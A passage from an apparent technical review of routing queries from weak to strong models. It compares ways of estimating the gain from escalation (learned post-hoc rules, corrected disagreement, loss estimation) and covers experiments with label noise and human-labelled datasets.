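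In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) define epistemic uncertainty as the distance between a model's predictions and those of the same model with an ideal prompt. Nobody can find the ideal prompt, so for questions about a supplied text they approximate the distance with three internal signals: whether the model relies on the text, understands it and answers honestly. With the same labelled data, the resulting score beat other trained methods by up to 13 points on a measure of how well a method ranks wrong answers for rejection.

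That result shows that the score predicts errors, but not that a stronger model would correct them. The ideal version has the same weights, so a fact missing from the weights may be missing from both versions, in which case the distance between them won't reveal the gap.

### Where is the boundary?

Some critics argue that there is no fixed boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty for these methods to find. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which is random to an onlooker but largely predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. The boundary also depends on the model class. Suppose the right answer is yes when exactly one of two features is present, and each feature is present half the time, independently of the other. A model that can only add up the features' separate effects will predict 50% however much data it is trained on, and so will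 every member of an ensemble of such models. A model that can combine the features gets every answer right.

Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even when the inputs and models are fixed. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one certain of yes and the other certain of no. Measured by mutual information, the learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum because the two models disagree completely. It is close to zero under definitions based on how many models remain possible, because the learner has excluded all but two.

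A router doesn't have to settle this dispute. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose calling uncertainty epistemic if the available experiments can reduce it, and a router's one available experiment is to ask its strong model. In the case of the two remaining models, a strong model that knows the answer raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, whatever we call the uncertainty. The ambiguity in the question about Georgia is noise for a router whose strong model sees the same words, but a system that can ask the user can reduce it.

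On this view, disagreement among an ensemble of weak models shows, at best, what more training could teach the weak model, not whether the strong model would answer correctly. The strong model may lack the same knowledge, as with the obscure facts in PopQA, or it may correctly answer questions on which all the weak models agree and are wrong.

The operator needs only one label per query to measure how much uncertainty the strong model resolves. With a perfect strong model, the average gain is about zero on the coin tosses and 50 points on the questions in group B. If the two are mixed in equal numbers, the operator sees only the average gain of 25 points and needs some feature of the queries to separate them. An ensemble's disagreement could be such a feature, even if it is a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

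## Can a router learn the gain from escalation directly?

A router can learn to predict the gain from escalation directly, without separating noise from missing knowledge. This requires a sample of past queries that both the weak and the strong model have answered. For a new query, a small predictor takes only the query and the weak model's output as input, so the strong model runs only if the router escalates.

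### Three rules that learn from both models

Jitkrittum and colleagues compare three rules of this kind, which they call post-hoc because the two models stay fixed. Each rule trains a predictor g(x) on held-out queries. With α as the escalation fee, they are:

| Rule | What g(x) predicts | Needs correct labels | Escalate when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | 1 if only the strong model is right, −1 if only the weak model is right, otherwise 0 | Yes | g(x) > α |
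| Diff-Prob | The strong model's probability for the correct label minus the weak model's | Yes | g(x) > α |
| MaxProb | The strong model's highest probability | No | g(x) minus the weak model's confidence > α |

Diff-01 minimises squared error, so its predictor learns the average target over queries it treats as similar. That average is the escalation gain, s(x) − w(x). One label per query is enough because the rule uses only this average, not each query's label distribution. On coin flips, the targets of 1 and −1 cancel in the average.

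A simpler target would lack this property. One of Pishehvar and colleagues' targets is 1 if the weak model is wrong and the strong model is right, and 0 otherwise. If both models guess a coin flip independently, the target is 1 in 25% of cases, so a router trained on it would predict a gain of 25 points where there is none. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that training labels based on one sampled answer per model can be systematically wrong when a model's success is random. Diff-01's targets are also noisy here, but their average is correct.

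Diff-Prob has a finer target, but Jitkrittum and colleagues train it with absolute error, which pushes predictions toward the median rather than the mean. If the difference is 0.5 on 40% of similar queries and zero on the rest, the mean is 0.20 and the median is zero. With a fee of 0.10, a predictor that learned the median would never escalate these queries. But if the difference matched the gain in accuracy, escalating them all would gain 0.20 per query on average, which is more than the fee.

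MaxProb doesn't need correct labels, but it treats the strong model's confidence as a reliable measure of its accuracy. For example, the dog specialist from the ImageNet experiment could be highly confident about a photograph of a teapot. MaxProb would learn to predict that high confidence, while the other two rules would learn to predict that the specialist is usually wrong about teapots.

The predictor in all three rules is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. Its inputs are the entropy of the weak model's forecast, the ten highest probabilities and the predicted class. Training it on 5,000 to 10,000 held-out images takes a few minutes.

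These inputs are enough to solve the 1,000-query example, in which the gain rises and then falls as the weak model's confidence grows. A small network can learn this pattern, which a threshold can't express. With 150 escalations, the network would pick exactly the learnable queries, as ranking by gain does.

The post-hoc rules beat a confidence threshold when Jitkrittum and colleagues added label noise to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. Diff-01 also did significantly better on a version of Mini-ImageNet with a noise rate of 60%, where the two models were a narrow and a wide version of the same network.

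Diff-01 also had a clear advantage when the training data contained ten times as many images of some classes as of others but the test data were balanced. The larger network did better on the rare classes, and Diff-01 learned to escalate images from those classes. On handwritten digits, where the strong model was nearly always right, the confidence threshold was competitive, as the theory predicts for a strong model with a constant error rate.

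### When the predictor has nothing to learn

If the strong model's errors are unpredictable, MaxProb can do no better than predict the strong model's average confidence for every query. If that average is 0.9, the rule escalates whenever the weak model's confidence is below 0.9 − α, which is an ordinary confidence threshold.

MaxProb also adds little when the strong model gives the true label probabilities. Its target is then max_y q(y | x), which the weak model was already trained to estimate. Jitkrittum and colleagues argue that if the weak model is accurate, a predictor that uses its output is unlikely to do better without additional information, such as fresh data. This holds even if the labels are noisy.

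A weak model can be calibrated without being accurate, though. If it gives 50% both to coin tosses and to questions with definite answers, a predictor given only its forecast has to estimate the same gain for both. More training data won't fix this, but better inputs might. Pishehvar and colleagues report that a trained probe of the weak model's internal state is substantially better than entropy at predicting whether escalation helps.

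Richer inputs make overfitting more likely, but even the small network can overfit. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained the dog specialist on all the dog images and 8% of the others, which made the difference between the two models harder to predict. Diff-01 did well on the data used to train the predictor but failed to generalise to the test images.

They also prove that a learned rule's regret is at most twice the root-mean-square error of its predicted gains. An error of 5 percentage points therefore adds at most 0.10 wrong answers per query. Even if the network can represent the true gain exactly, halving the bound takes about 16 times as many training queries.

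### Routers trained on preferences and rewards

Open-ended requests often have no correct label, so some routers learn from people's judgments of the answers. RouteLLM, a router by Ong and colleagues, predicts which of two models' answers a person would prefer. According to *Smart Model Routing*, it can be moved to a new pair of models without retraining, but it works less well the more the new pair's quality gaps differ from the old pair's.

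*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) predicts the average score that each language model's answers to a prompt would get from a reward model, a model that grades answers. Predicting an average avoids basing the decision on one lucky answer. The method also scales better than training a router on which model wins, because it predicts each model's score separately.

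Learned routers can still send queries to an expensive model when a cheaper one would answer equally well. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, studied RouterBench, a benchmark with recorded answers and costs for 11 models. As they raised the limit on the price per query, several routers sent almost every query to GPT-4, the strongest model. An ideal router that chose the cheapest of the equally good answers would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

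On 94.7% of the queries, models with different prices did equally well. On these queries, a router based on regression chose the more expensive model 97.6% of the time. When Lai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score from the predictions, that share fell to roughly 50%. The router had favoured expensive models because the regression pulled its predictions for each model towards that model's average, and expensive models have higher averages.

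The same shrinkage would affect noisy queries. If the strong model is 10 points better on average and the router pulls every prediction halfway to that average, it will predict a gain of 5 points on a query whose label is random, where the true gain is zero. With a fee of 2 points, it will escalate. This problem arises when the operator compares the predicted gain with a fee. A router that escalates a fixed share of queries makes the same choices with or without the shrinkage, because the order of the queries doesn't change.

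Subtracting the averages often increased errors where the models really differed, so it isn't a good remedy. Lai and colleagues instead trained a router to rank models by quality and to put the cheaper one first when quality is equal or nearly equal. This cut costs while keeping accuracy competitive.

### Corrected disagreement

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, estimate the gain without correct labels or human judgments. They start from the optimal escalation rule. Let a be the weak model's answer, q(y) the probability that answer y is correct, and u(y) the probability that the strong model gives answer y. The strong model's answer is a random draw from u, so it is right with probability Σ q(y)u(y), and the escalation gain is

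Σ q(y)u(y) − q(a).

The router doesn't know q. Noorani and colleagues replace it with u, which treats the strong model's distribution of answers as the true one. The gain becomes

Σ u(y)² − u(a) = [1 − u(a)] − [1 − Σ u(y)²].

The first bracket is the chance that the strong model disagrees with the weak model's answer. The second is the chance that two independent answers from the strong model disagree with each other. The difference is called corrected disagreement. Some examples:

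| Strong model's answers | Weak model's answer | Disagreement | Self-disagreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% A, 50% B | C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% B, 5% A | A | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.855 |
| 95% A, 5% B | A | 0.05 | 0.095 | −0.045 |

Without the correction, disagreement in the first row would be 0.50, even though the strong model is equally likely to give the weak model's answer or another one. The correction reduces that disagreement to zero. It does not reduce the disagreement in the second row to zero, because the strong model assigns the weak model's answer zero probability and would itself be right half the time.

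The last row is negative because the strong model samples its answer and occasionally draws B when it should have kept A. If the strong model always gives its most probable answer, this doesn't happen, and the same substitution gives a gain of max_y u(y) − u(a).

The self-disagreement term has the same formula, 1 − Σ q(y)², as the irreducible loss on the doubled Brier scale, but uses the strong model's answers in place of human labels. Corrected disagreement therefore measures noise by how much the strong model's answers vary, which is reliable only if they vary as much as the labels do.

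Noorani and colleagues train two small probes on the weak model's internal state to avoid running the strong model on every query. For training, they collect several answers from each model on a set of queries. One probe predicts the share of the strong model's answers that differ from a given weak-model answer, and the other predicts the share of pairs of strong-model answers that differ. A program or a language model checks whether two answers are equivalent, so nobody has to label which answers are correct.

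### Results on mathematics and code

Noorani and colleagues first compared the scores themselves, using many samples to estimate each probability accurately. When the router could escalate up to 40% of queries, both raw and corrected disagreement did better than a perfect confidence score, which ranks queries by the weak model's true chance of being wrong. At very high escalation rates, the perfect confidence score did slightly better because it avoids escalating the rare queries that only the weak model gets right.

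They then tested the trained predictors on three benchmarks:

- MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with Phi-3.5-mini as the weak model and GPT-4o-mini as the strong one
- Spider, which asks for database queries, with Qwen3-1.7B and OmniSQL-7B
- AceCode, a set of programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B

The table shows accuracy when the weak model answers each query once and 10% of queries are escalated. Token entropy is the weak model's average uncertainty about each next token. The correctness probe is trained on labelled examples to predict whether the weak model's answer is right, and the oracle ranks queries by the true gain from escalation.

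| Router | MATH-500 | Spider | AceCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 0.380 | 0.499 | 0.447 |
| Token entropy | 0.427 | 0.530 | 0.475 |
| Correctness probe | 0.415 | 0.557 | 0.471 |
| Raw disagreement | 0.418 | 0.559 | 0.484 |
| Corrected disagreement | 0.452 | 0.563 | 0.486 |
| Oracle | 0.479 | 0.598 | 0.547 |

On MATH-500, corrected disagreement achieved 73% of the oracle's improvement, compared with 38% for raw disagreement. On the other two benchmarks, the correction added only 0.4 and 0.2 points, so nearly all of the benefit came from comparing the two models.

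The correctness probe is a weak baseline because it is trained only to predict whether the weak model is right. None of the competing routers was trained on the gain from escalation, as Diff-01 is. The results show that corrected disagreement can beat a router that is trained with labels but predicts something other than the gain. They don't show whether it would beat a router trained with labels to predict the gain itself.

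Taking several weak answers per question can also replace some escalation. On MATH-500, the most common of eight weak answers gave an accuracy of 0.467 with no escalation, better than one weak answer with 10% escalation. The share of the eight answers that agree is also a good confidence score. Routing by this score gave an accuracy of 0.694 at 50% escalation, slightly ahead of corrected disagreement at 0.686. The score did much worse on the two coding benchmarks, where equivalent answers are harder to recognise.

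### Results on multi-step tasks

An agent, a model that takes a series of actions, can escalate individual steps. Steps are hard to label because one may look sensible but cause a failure much later. But two actions are easy to compare. Noorani and colleagues count them as equal if they have the same effect, for example if both call the same function with the same arguments.

The router's choices affect which situations it reaches, since an action by the strong model may lead somewhere the weak model would never have gone. Noorani and colleagues therefore collected training data in rounds, each time running the current router and adding the situations it reached to the data.

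On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the weak model was Qwen3-8B and the strong one was a model trained specially for the task. The share of 200 shopping tasks completed successfully was:

| Router | 20% of steps escalated | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected disagreement | 0.210 | 0.460 | 0.765 |
| Raw disagreement | 0.065 | 0.260 | 0.715 |
| Agreement among weak answers | 0.045 | 0.145 | 0.410 |
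| Token entropy | 0.040 | 0.150 | 0.405 |
| Random | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.505 |

At a 20% escalation rate, every method except corrected disagreement did worse than escalating at random. With only 200 tasks, corrected disagreement's lead over random escalation could be chance at 20%, but its lead at 40% is far too large to be chance. The correction probably matters here because a shopper often has several equally good next steps, so the strong model can differ from the weak one without improving on it. But the advantage depends on the measure. At 60%, raw disagreement had a higher average task score than corrected disagreement, 0.880 against 0.828.

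On BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step function calls, Qwen3-8B escalated to GPT-5-mini. Both kinds of disagreement beat the best of the other label-free methods, but the correction made no statistically significant difference. Noorani and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant difference to GPT-5-mini, which also struggled with the tasks. The test set had only 40 tasks, which could also have been too few to detect a moderate benefit.

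### A strong model that is consistently wrong

If a strong model gives the same wrong answer every time, its self-disagreement is zero. If the weak model gives a different answer, corrected disagreement is 1, the highest possible score. But the true gain from escalation is zero if the weak model is also wrong and −1 if it is right.

Larger models don't necessarily make fewer such mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model's default answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. They counted these errors in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. As models improve, self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of their mistakes.

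A weak model that is consistently wrong is less of a problem. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that Gemma3-1B repeated its wrong answers so consistently that semantic entropy stayed near zero on every dataset, leaving the router with no signal. Comparing two models can expose such errors, because different models rarely share them. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

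The router must still predict the disagreement from the weak model's internal state, which is harder for these errors. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes trained to detect a model's errors scored an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones. Letting a second model read the answer helped, and even a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.825 to 0.845. However, the second model then has to run on every query.

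Label noise causes a similar problem if the strong model always gives the same answer to a disputed question. For the passage about Sir James, 63 of 100 annotators chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. If the strong model answers "entailment" every time and the weak model answers "neutral", corrected disagreement is 1, while the true gain is 0.63 − 0.35 = 0.28. If the labels were split evenly between the two answers, corrected disagreement would still be 1, but the gain would be zero.

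Noorani and colleagues' experiments don't test this case. Their single-answer benchmarks have definite answers, so the strong model's variation there reflects gaps in its knowledge rather than disagreement among people. An operator can check for the problem by labelling a sample of high-scoring queries. Averaging Diff-01's target over 400 such queries estimates the mean gain from escalating high-scoring queries, with a standard error of at most 5 points.

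### What each method needs

Learning the gain with Diff-01 requires one correct label per query and an answer from each model. Loss estimation from repeated labels requires at least two labels per query. It doesn't require answers from the strong model, because it assumes that the strong model gives the true label probabilities. Corrected disagreement requires no labels, but it needs several answers from each model.

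Avoiding labels doesn't always save money. In the earlier example, loss estimation needed $1,000 of labels for 5,000 queries, at 10 cents a label. If a strong answer costs 5 cents, Diff-01 costs $750 for the same queries, and corrected disagreement, which uses ten strong answers per query and no labels, costs $2,500. These figures leave out the cost of running the weak model. If a label takes an expert's time and costs $5, loss estimation costs $50,000 and Diff-01 costs $25,250, while corrected disagreement still costs $2,500.

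All three methods can adapt to a new fee by changing a number, but they differ when the operator wants to change the loss function. Peale and colleagues compared their method, loss estimation, with a supervised router that predicts the reducible loss from the input and the weak model's forecast. On a fixed loss, the supervised router performed very well and beat loss estimation on some datasets. When they trained it on log loss for SNLI's sentence pairs and then judged it by other losses, it did worse, while loss estimation still worked well.

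The supervised router can be retrained for the new loss, perhaps in minutes if the operator has kept the labels and both models' answers. The flexibility of loss estimation is therefore most useful when the loss changes often or differs between users. Replacing the strong model takes more work with the learned rules, since they need the new model's answers to the training queries. Corrected disagreement counts two answers as either the same or different, so it doesn't cover losses that grade probabilities or treat some errors as worse than others.

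Peale and colleagues' method can also abstain, which a prediction of the gain alone doesn't allow. A gain of zero can mean that both models are right or that both are guessing. Corrected disagreement could be extended to abstention, because treating the strong model's distribution as the truth makes disagreement the weak model's error rate and self-disagreement the strong model's. The three costs would then be:

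- answer: disagreement
- escalate: self-disagreement + α
- abstain: β

Suppose α = 0.10, β = 0.35 and the strong model is split evenly between the weak model's answer and another. The estimated costs of answering, escalating and abstaining are then 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35, so the router abstains. Noorani and colleagues didn't test this extension. It would fail on a disputed question if the strong model always gave the same answer as the weak one, because the estimated cost of answering would be zero.

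## Does separating the uncertainties improve routing in experiments?

Separating noise from missing knowledge clearly improves routing when researchers add the noise themselves, but most of the improvement disappears on data labelled by people once the weak model is calibrated.

### Random labels in CIFAR-100

Jitkrittum and colleagues added label noise to CIFAR-100 by picking 0, 10 or 25 of its 100 classes and giving every training image in them a random label. They then trained two image classifiers on the noisy labels, with the 8-layer ResNet-8 as the weak model and the 14-layer ResNet-14 as the strong one.

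With label noise, the post-hoc rules, which learn from both models' past answers, beat a confidence threshold over a large range of escalation rates. They also beat it in a test with 25 noisy classes and three models in sequence, the third of which was ResNet-32.

With 25 noisy classes, a quarter of the test images come from classes that neither model could learn. If the weak model is least confident on exactly those images, the deferral curve stays flat until the router has escalated 25% of all images. By then, random escalation would have closed a quarter of the accuracy gap between the two models. The learned rules avoid this by not escalating images where the weak model's confidence is extremely low.

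This kind of noise is unusually easy for a learned rule to recognise. Random labels spread the weak model's forecast over 100 classes, so noisy images fall at the very bottom of the confidence range. A photograph that could show either a deer or a horse doesn't produce a distinctive forecast, because the weak model may also be split evenly between the two when it hasn't learned the difference.

Soen and colleagues ran a variant of the experiment 11 times, with randomly flipped labels in ten classes. On clean data, a confidence threshold did about as well as the learned rules. In their tests on corrupted data, which also included rare classes and specialist strong models, it did consistently worse than their own learned rule.

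Their test labels were clean, so every test image had a definite answer that the models had failed to learn. The experiment therefore shows what happens when both models lack the same knowledge. The router wastes as many escalations as it would on random labels, but the operator could fix this by training the strong model on clean labels.

Noise in the images can have the same effect. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) reports that the large model also did poorly on noisy CIFAR-100 images, so escalation couldn't make up for the small model's mistakes. On corrupted images from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the large model stayed accurate and the problem was the routing.

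Experiments with injected noise show that confidence-based routing can fail as the theory predicts, but they can't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers choose how much noise to add and where.

### Three synthetic tests

Peale and colleagues used simulated data to vary which inputs had noisy labels. Each input was a single number x drawn from a standard bell curve, and a known function gave the true chance that its label was yes. They trained a small network on 10,000 inputs with one label each, collected 100 labels for each of 5,000 calibration inputs, and tested the routers on another 500,000 inputs. The strong model output the true chance. One router escalated the queries with the highest entropy, and the other escalated those with the highest reducible loss, as estimated by the bin-and-estimate procedure.

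In the first test, the true chance oscillates rapidly when x is between about −1 and 1, and slowly outside that range. A small network tends to smooth over the fast waves. If it averages them out completely, its forecasts in the middle lie between 30% and 70%, with an average reducible Brier loss of 0.043. It can follow the slow waves, including the points where the true chance is 50%. An entropy-based router escalates queries at those points along with the queries the network hasn't learned. Ranking queries by estimated reducible loss did much better, even though the small network was well calibrated.

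On the second function, routing by estimated reducible loss did almost no better than routing by entropy. The chance of yes is 0 below −1 and 1 above 1, and in between it swings rapidly from 0 to 1 and back. The noise there ranges from none, where the chance is 0 or 1, to its maximum, where the chance is 50%. But the weak model predicts about 50% throughout the middle and is nearly certain elsewhere, so all the reducible loss is where its confidence is low. In the middle, its Brier loss is 0.25, of which on average half is noise and half is reducible. Entropy already ranks these queries first.

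The third function shows how the choice of bins can hide a real difference. The last two columns assume that the weak model averages out the rapid swings completely:

| Input x | Share of inputs | True chance of yes | Forecast | Reducible Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 16% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| −1 to −0.5 | 15% | Swings between 25% and 75% | 50% | 0.031 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 19% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
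| 0 to 0.5 | 19% | Swings between 25% and 75% | 50% | 0.031 |
| Above 0.5 | 31% | Swings between 0% and 50% | 25% | 0.031 |

Half the inputs get a forecast of 50% and half get 25%. The average reducible loss is 0.021 in the first half and 0.019 in the second, so a router that uses only the forecast can hardly do better than chance. If it escalated 60% of queries, it would capture 62% of the possible improvement, while a router that uses ten equal bins based on x would capture 92%. Peale and colleagues found the same ordering with a trained network.

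### Human labels

Peale and colleagues then tested three datasets in which people disagree:

| Dataset | Task | Weak model | Labels per input | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Small photographs | ResNet-34, 87% accurate | At least 47 | 5,000 |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs | BERT, 85% accurate | 5 | 5,000 |
| ChaosNLI | Sentence pairs | RoBERTa-large | 100 | About 1,550 |

They used about as many further inputs from each dataset for calibration.

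When the weak models were used as trained, without recalibration, ranking by estimated reducible loss often did significantly better than ranking by entropy. After recalibration, most methods converged towards the best deferral curve the bins allowed, and most of the advantage disappeared. Peale and colleagues conclude that the advantage came mostly from miscalibration rather than from separating the two kinds of loss.

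For example, suppose a weak model is 95% confident in one bin but right only 70% of the time, and 85% confident in another and right 85% of the time. Routing by entropy escalates the second bin first. The bin-and-estimate procedure uses the labels to detect that the first bin has the higher loss, but ordinary recalibration detects this too and needs only one label per input.

The label used to calibrate the weak model should come from a randomly chosen annotator. If the labels for every query in a bin split 60/40 and the weak model always picks the more popular one, its answers match the majority vote 100% of the time but a random annotator's label only 60% of the time. Calibrating the model to the majority vote would therefore give it 100% confidence on disputed questions.

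*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports this kind of problem on CIFAR-10H, where ordinary temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a model's forecasts by one common factor, left the classifier overconfident. Methods that used the share of annotators who chose each label corrected most of the error. Voted labels can still help if the method allows for disagreement among annotators. On ChaosNLI, one such method cut RoBERTa-large's calibration error from 10.6% to 4.2% using only the voted label for each sentence pair.

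### Why calibration leaves little to gain

Peale and colleagues offer two explanations for the convergence. The first is that total and reducible loss rise together. If they do, the least confident queries also gain the most from escalation, and routing doesn't require an estimate of how much of the loss is noise.

Calibration produces part of this relationship. If a calibrated model gives every yes-or-no query in a bin the same forecast p, its average Brier loss in that bin is p(1 − p). The reducible loss is part of that total, so it is at most 0.0475 at a forecast of 95% and at most 0.25 at 50%. Confident bins therefore have little reducible loss, and separating the losses can change the order mainly among uncertain bins. This limit doesn't apply to an overconfident model, which can have large reducible losses even in bins where its confidence is high.

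The second explanation is that the bins average the difference away. A blurry deer and a sharp deer photographed from an odd angle may get the same label and confidence and so share a bin, although only the second image gains from escalation. This happens in the third synthetic test. Peale and colleagues found that total and irreducible loss were highly correlated across the bins of all three datasets, and they suggest that either the training process or the bins could be responsible. They relate the correlation to the correlated estimates that Mucsányi and colleagues reported. They tried feature-based bins only on synthetic data.

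In a separate benchmark, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) calculated each image's total and reducible loss from its annotators' labels, without using bins. On CIFAR-10H, the rank correlation between the two was 0.99 under log loss. Selecting images by a perfect estimate of total loss would therefore give almost the same set as selecting them by a perfect estimate of reducible loss, and finer bins could add very little. Their networks differed from Peale and colleagues', but the correlation makes the first explanation more likely for this dataset.

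The correlation depends on how the model was trained. Paplhám and colleagues also used eight image datasets from fields such as microscopy and plankton and tree identification. When they trained classifiers on the full distribution of annotators' labels instead of one label per image, the median correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.76. On one of the tree datasets, Treeversity#6, it fell from 0.95 to 0.52, and the reducible share of the total loss fell from 59% to 23%.

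The noise in a dataset doesn't change when the model improves, so those shares imply that the reducible loss on Treeversity#6 fell by about four fifths. Separating the two losses therefore matters more as the weak model learns how people disagree, but by then there is much less to gain from escalating.

Existing estimates also fall well short of what separating the uncertainties could achieve. On Treeversity#6 and Pig, two datasets where total and reducible loss clearly differ, Paplhám and colleagues tested whether combining a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates was better than using one alone. They measured the distance from the best possible trade-offs between total loss, reducible loss and the share of images the model keeps, where 0 is a perfect method and 1 is a random ordering. Combining the estimates reduced this distance by a median of only 9% on Treeversity#6 and 4% on Pig.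 The remaining distances were 0.28 on Treeversity#6 and 0.40 on Pig.

These results show that noisy human labels don't always harm a confidence-based router much, but losses could be larger in other settings. The strong model is perfect by construction on Peale and colleagues' human-labelled data, so their tests leave out queries that neither model can answer, such as the obscure facts in PopQA.

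### A gain that came from label counts

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) found a large advantage from separating the uncertainties on ChaosNLI, but in a different setting. A language model predicted how annotators would label 3,113 sentence pairs, and the system could obtain expert labels for 10% of them. Each pair started with zero to ten human labels.

| How the system chose pairs | Error removed |
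|---|---|
| Estimated epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Entropy | 8.2 |

The error is the distance between the predicted and actual shares of each label, added up over the chosen pairs. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, but the advantage disappeared with smaller budgets. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well as ranking by epistemic uncertainty. Lail's method had estimated that the model's predictions were about equally trustworthy on every pair, so the ranking mostly followed the label counts.

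An ordinary router can't use this information, because new queries arrive without labels. In Lail's simulations, the gain from separating the uncertainties depended instead on differences in how much evidence was behind each forecast. There was no gain when all items had the same amount. When the model was much more reliable on some items than on others, and the method identified which, entropy did little better than choosing at random. Separation still had an advantage of 50 percentage points of the achievable error reduction when the most disputed items also tended to be the least familiar.

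Separating the uncertainties can therefore still be useful when noise and missing knowledge are correlated, provided that something besides the forecast shows where the model is unreliable. Lail tried using a measure of how similar each item was to those already labelled, but the sentence pairs were short and alike, which left the measure little to distinguish them by. According to Lail, no public dataset combines many labels per item with real variation in how familiar the model is with each item.

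### Changing the loss

Peale and colleagues' method may be useful even where it doesn't improve the choice of queries, because it kept working on SNLI when the loss function changed. The supervised router trained on log loss got worse the more the new loss differed from log loss. For example, that router would escalate the overconfident 60/40 query from the earlier loss comparison even when the operator counts only errors and escalation gains nothing.

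The comparison is weaker evidence for separating the uncertainties than it seems. A router that uses total uncertainty can also adapt to a new loss, by recomputing the weak model's expected loss from its forecast. The test therefore shows the advantage of storing probabilities and labels over training a router for one particular loss, but not that routing requires identifying which part of the loss is noise.

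### Adding abstention

In their last test on SNLI, Peale and colleagues fixed the escalation fee α at 0.05 and raised the abstention penalty β from 0.1 to 0.8. A router that could answer, escalate or abstain had lower costs than both a router that could only answer or escalate and one that could only answer or abstain. On the other datasets, it did better than both or about as well.

Estimating the noise is useful here because the choice between escalating and abstaining depends on the irreducible loss. However, part of the benefit comes just from having a third option. The comparison didn't include a router with two thresholds on a single confidence score, like the one Zellinger and colleagues tested. If total and irreducible loss are as closely related on SNLI as Peale and colleagues report, two thresholds might do nearly as well.

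### A check before building a noise-aware router

Peale and colleagues expect separation to help when reducible and irreducible uncertainty are "not too correlated", and they recommend finding out whether it matters before building a router. An operator can do this with one label per query:

1. Collect 1,000 queries from real traffic, each with a label from a randomly chosen annotator, and use them to recalibrate the weak model.
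2. Collect 2,000 more labelled queries and run both models on them.
3. Sort these by the weak model's recalibrated confidence and divide them into ten groups of 200.
4. In each group, average Diff-01's target (1, −1 or 0 for each query) to estimate the escalation gain.

At 10 cents per label and 5 cents per answer from the strong model, this costs $400, not counting the weak model. The standard error of each group's average is at most about 7 points.

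If the gain rises steadily as confidence falls, a confidence threshold already puts the groups in the right order. If the least confident groups gain less than the groups above them, the threshold wastes escalations. Queries like those in the 1,000-query example would gain an average of about 0, 18 and 35 points in the three least confident groups. The operator could then train Diff-01 on the same answers and labels before trying anything more elaborate.

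If the gain is low, a second label for each of the 200 least confident queries can help explain why, at a cost of another $20. On yes-or-no questions, two labels that disagree about half the time suggest that the labels are close to random, while labels that almost always agree suggest that the questions have answers neither model knows.

A low-confidence group can still mix queries that gain a lot from escalation with queries that gain little, as the third synthetic test shows. The operator should also compare gains within these groups, using features available before escalation, such as a question's topic or an image's sharpness. With only 100 queries on each side of a comparison, the standard error of the difference can reach 14 percentage points, so detecting a moderate difference requires a larger sample. If a feature separates high gains from low ones, adding it to the router's inputs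 may help more than a better estimate of uncertainty from the same forecast.

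## How often do language model routers escalate in vain?

In one test on school mathematics problems, about two thirds of a router's escalations failed to correct an answer, mostly because the strong model got the problem wrong too.

### Three kinds of low-confidence query

When a weak model is unsure of its answer, the query may be of three kinds:

- The strong model knows the answer, as with the lengths of the two obscure rivers.
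- There is a definite answer, but neither model knows it.
- No single answer is right, as with the passage about Sir James.

Escalation helps only if the strong model knows the answer. If neither model does, the cause is missing knowledge rather than label noise.

Most benchmarks can't separate the two kinds of query on which escalation fails, because they accept one answer per question and mark each model right or wrong. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* includes a question about the number of levels in a game. Both 256 (all the levels) and 21 (the levels before the game stops getting harder) are valid answers. If the answer key contains only 256, escalation counts as useful when the weak model outputs 21 and the strong model outputs 256, and as harmful when the outputs are swapped.

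### An early router with an "unsolvable" class

*AutoMix* (2023) describes a router that divides queries into Simple (the weak model can answer), Complex (only the strong model can) and Unsolvable (neither can), and tries to escalate only the complex ones. The weak model answers a question about a supplied text, then checks whether the text supports its answer. The router uses the result of this check and its record on past queries to estimate how likely each class is, then picks the action with the higher expected reward.

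The weak and strong models were versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and a call cost 1 unit for the weak model and 50 for the strong one. On CNLI, a set of questions about confidentiality agreements, the strong model's advantage was largest where the check gave the weak model's answer high confidence, because the weak model never answered "entailment" and the strong model never answered "contradiction". Escalating low-confidence answers would therefore have sent the wrong queries to the strong model, but the router learned the reversed pattern from past data. It raised accuracy from the weak model's 40.1% to 43.5% at a cost of 6.7 units per query. The strong model alone reached 55.5% at 50 units, so the router's accuracy gain per unit of extra cost was 89% higher.

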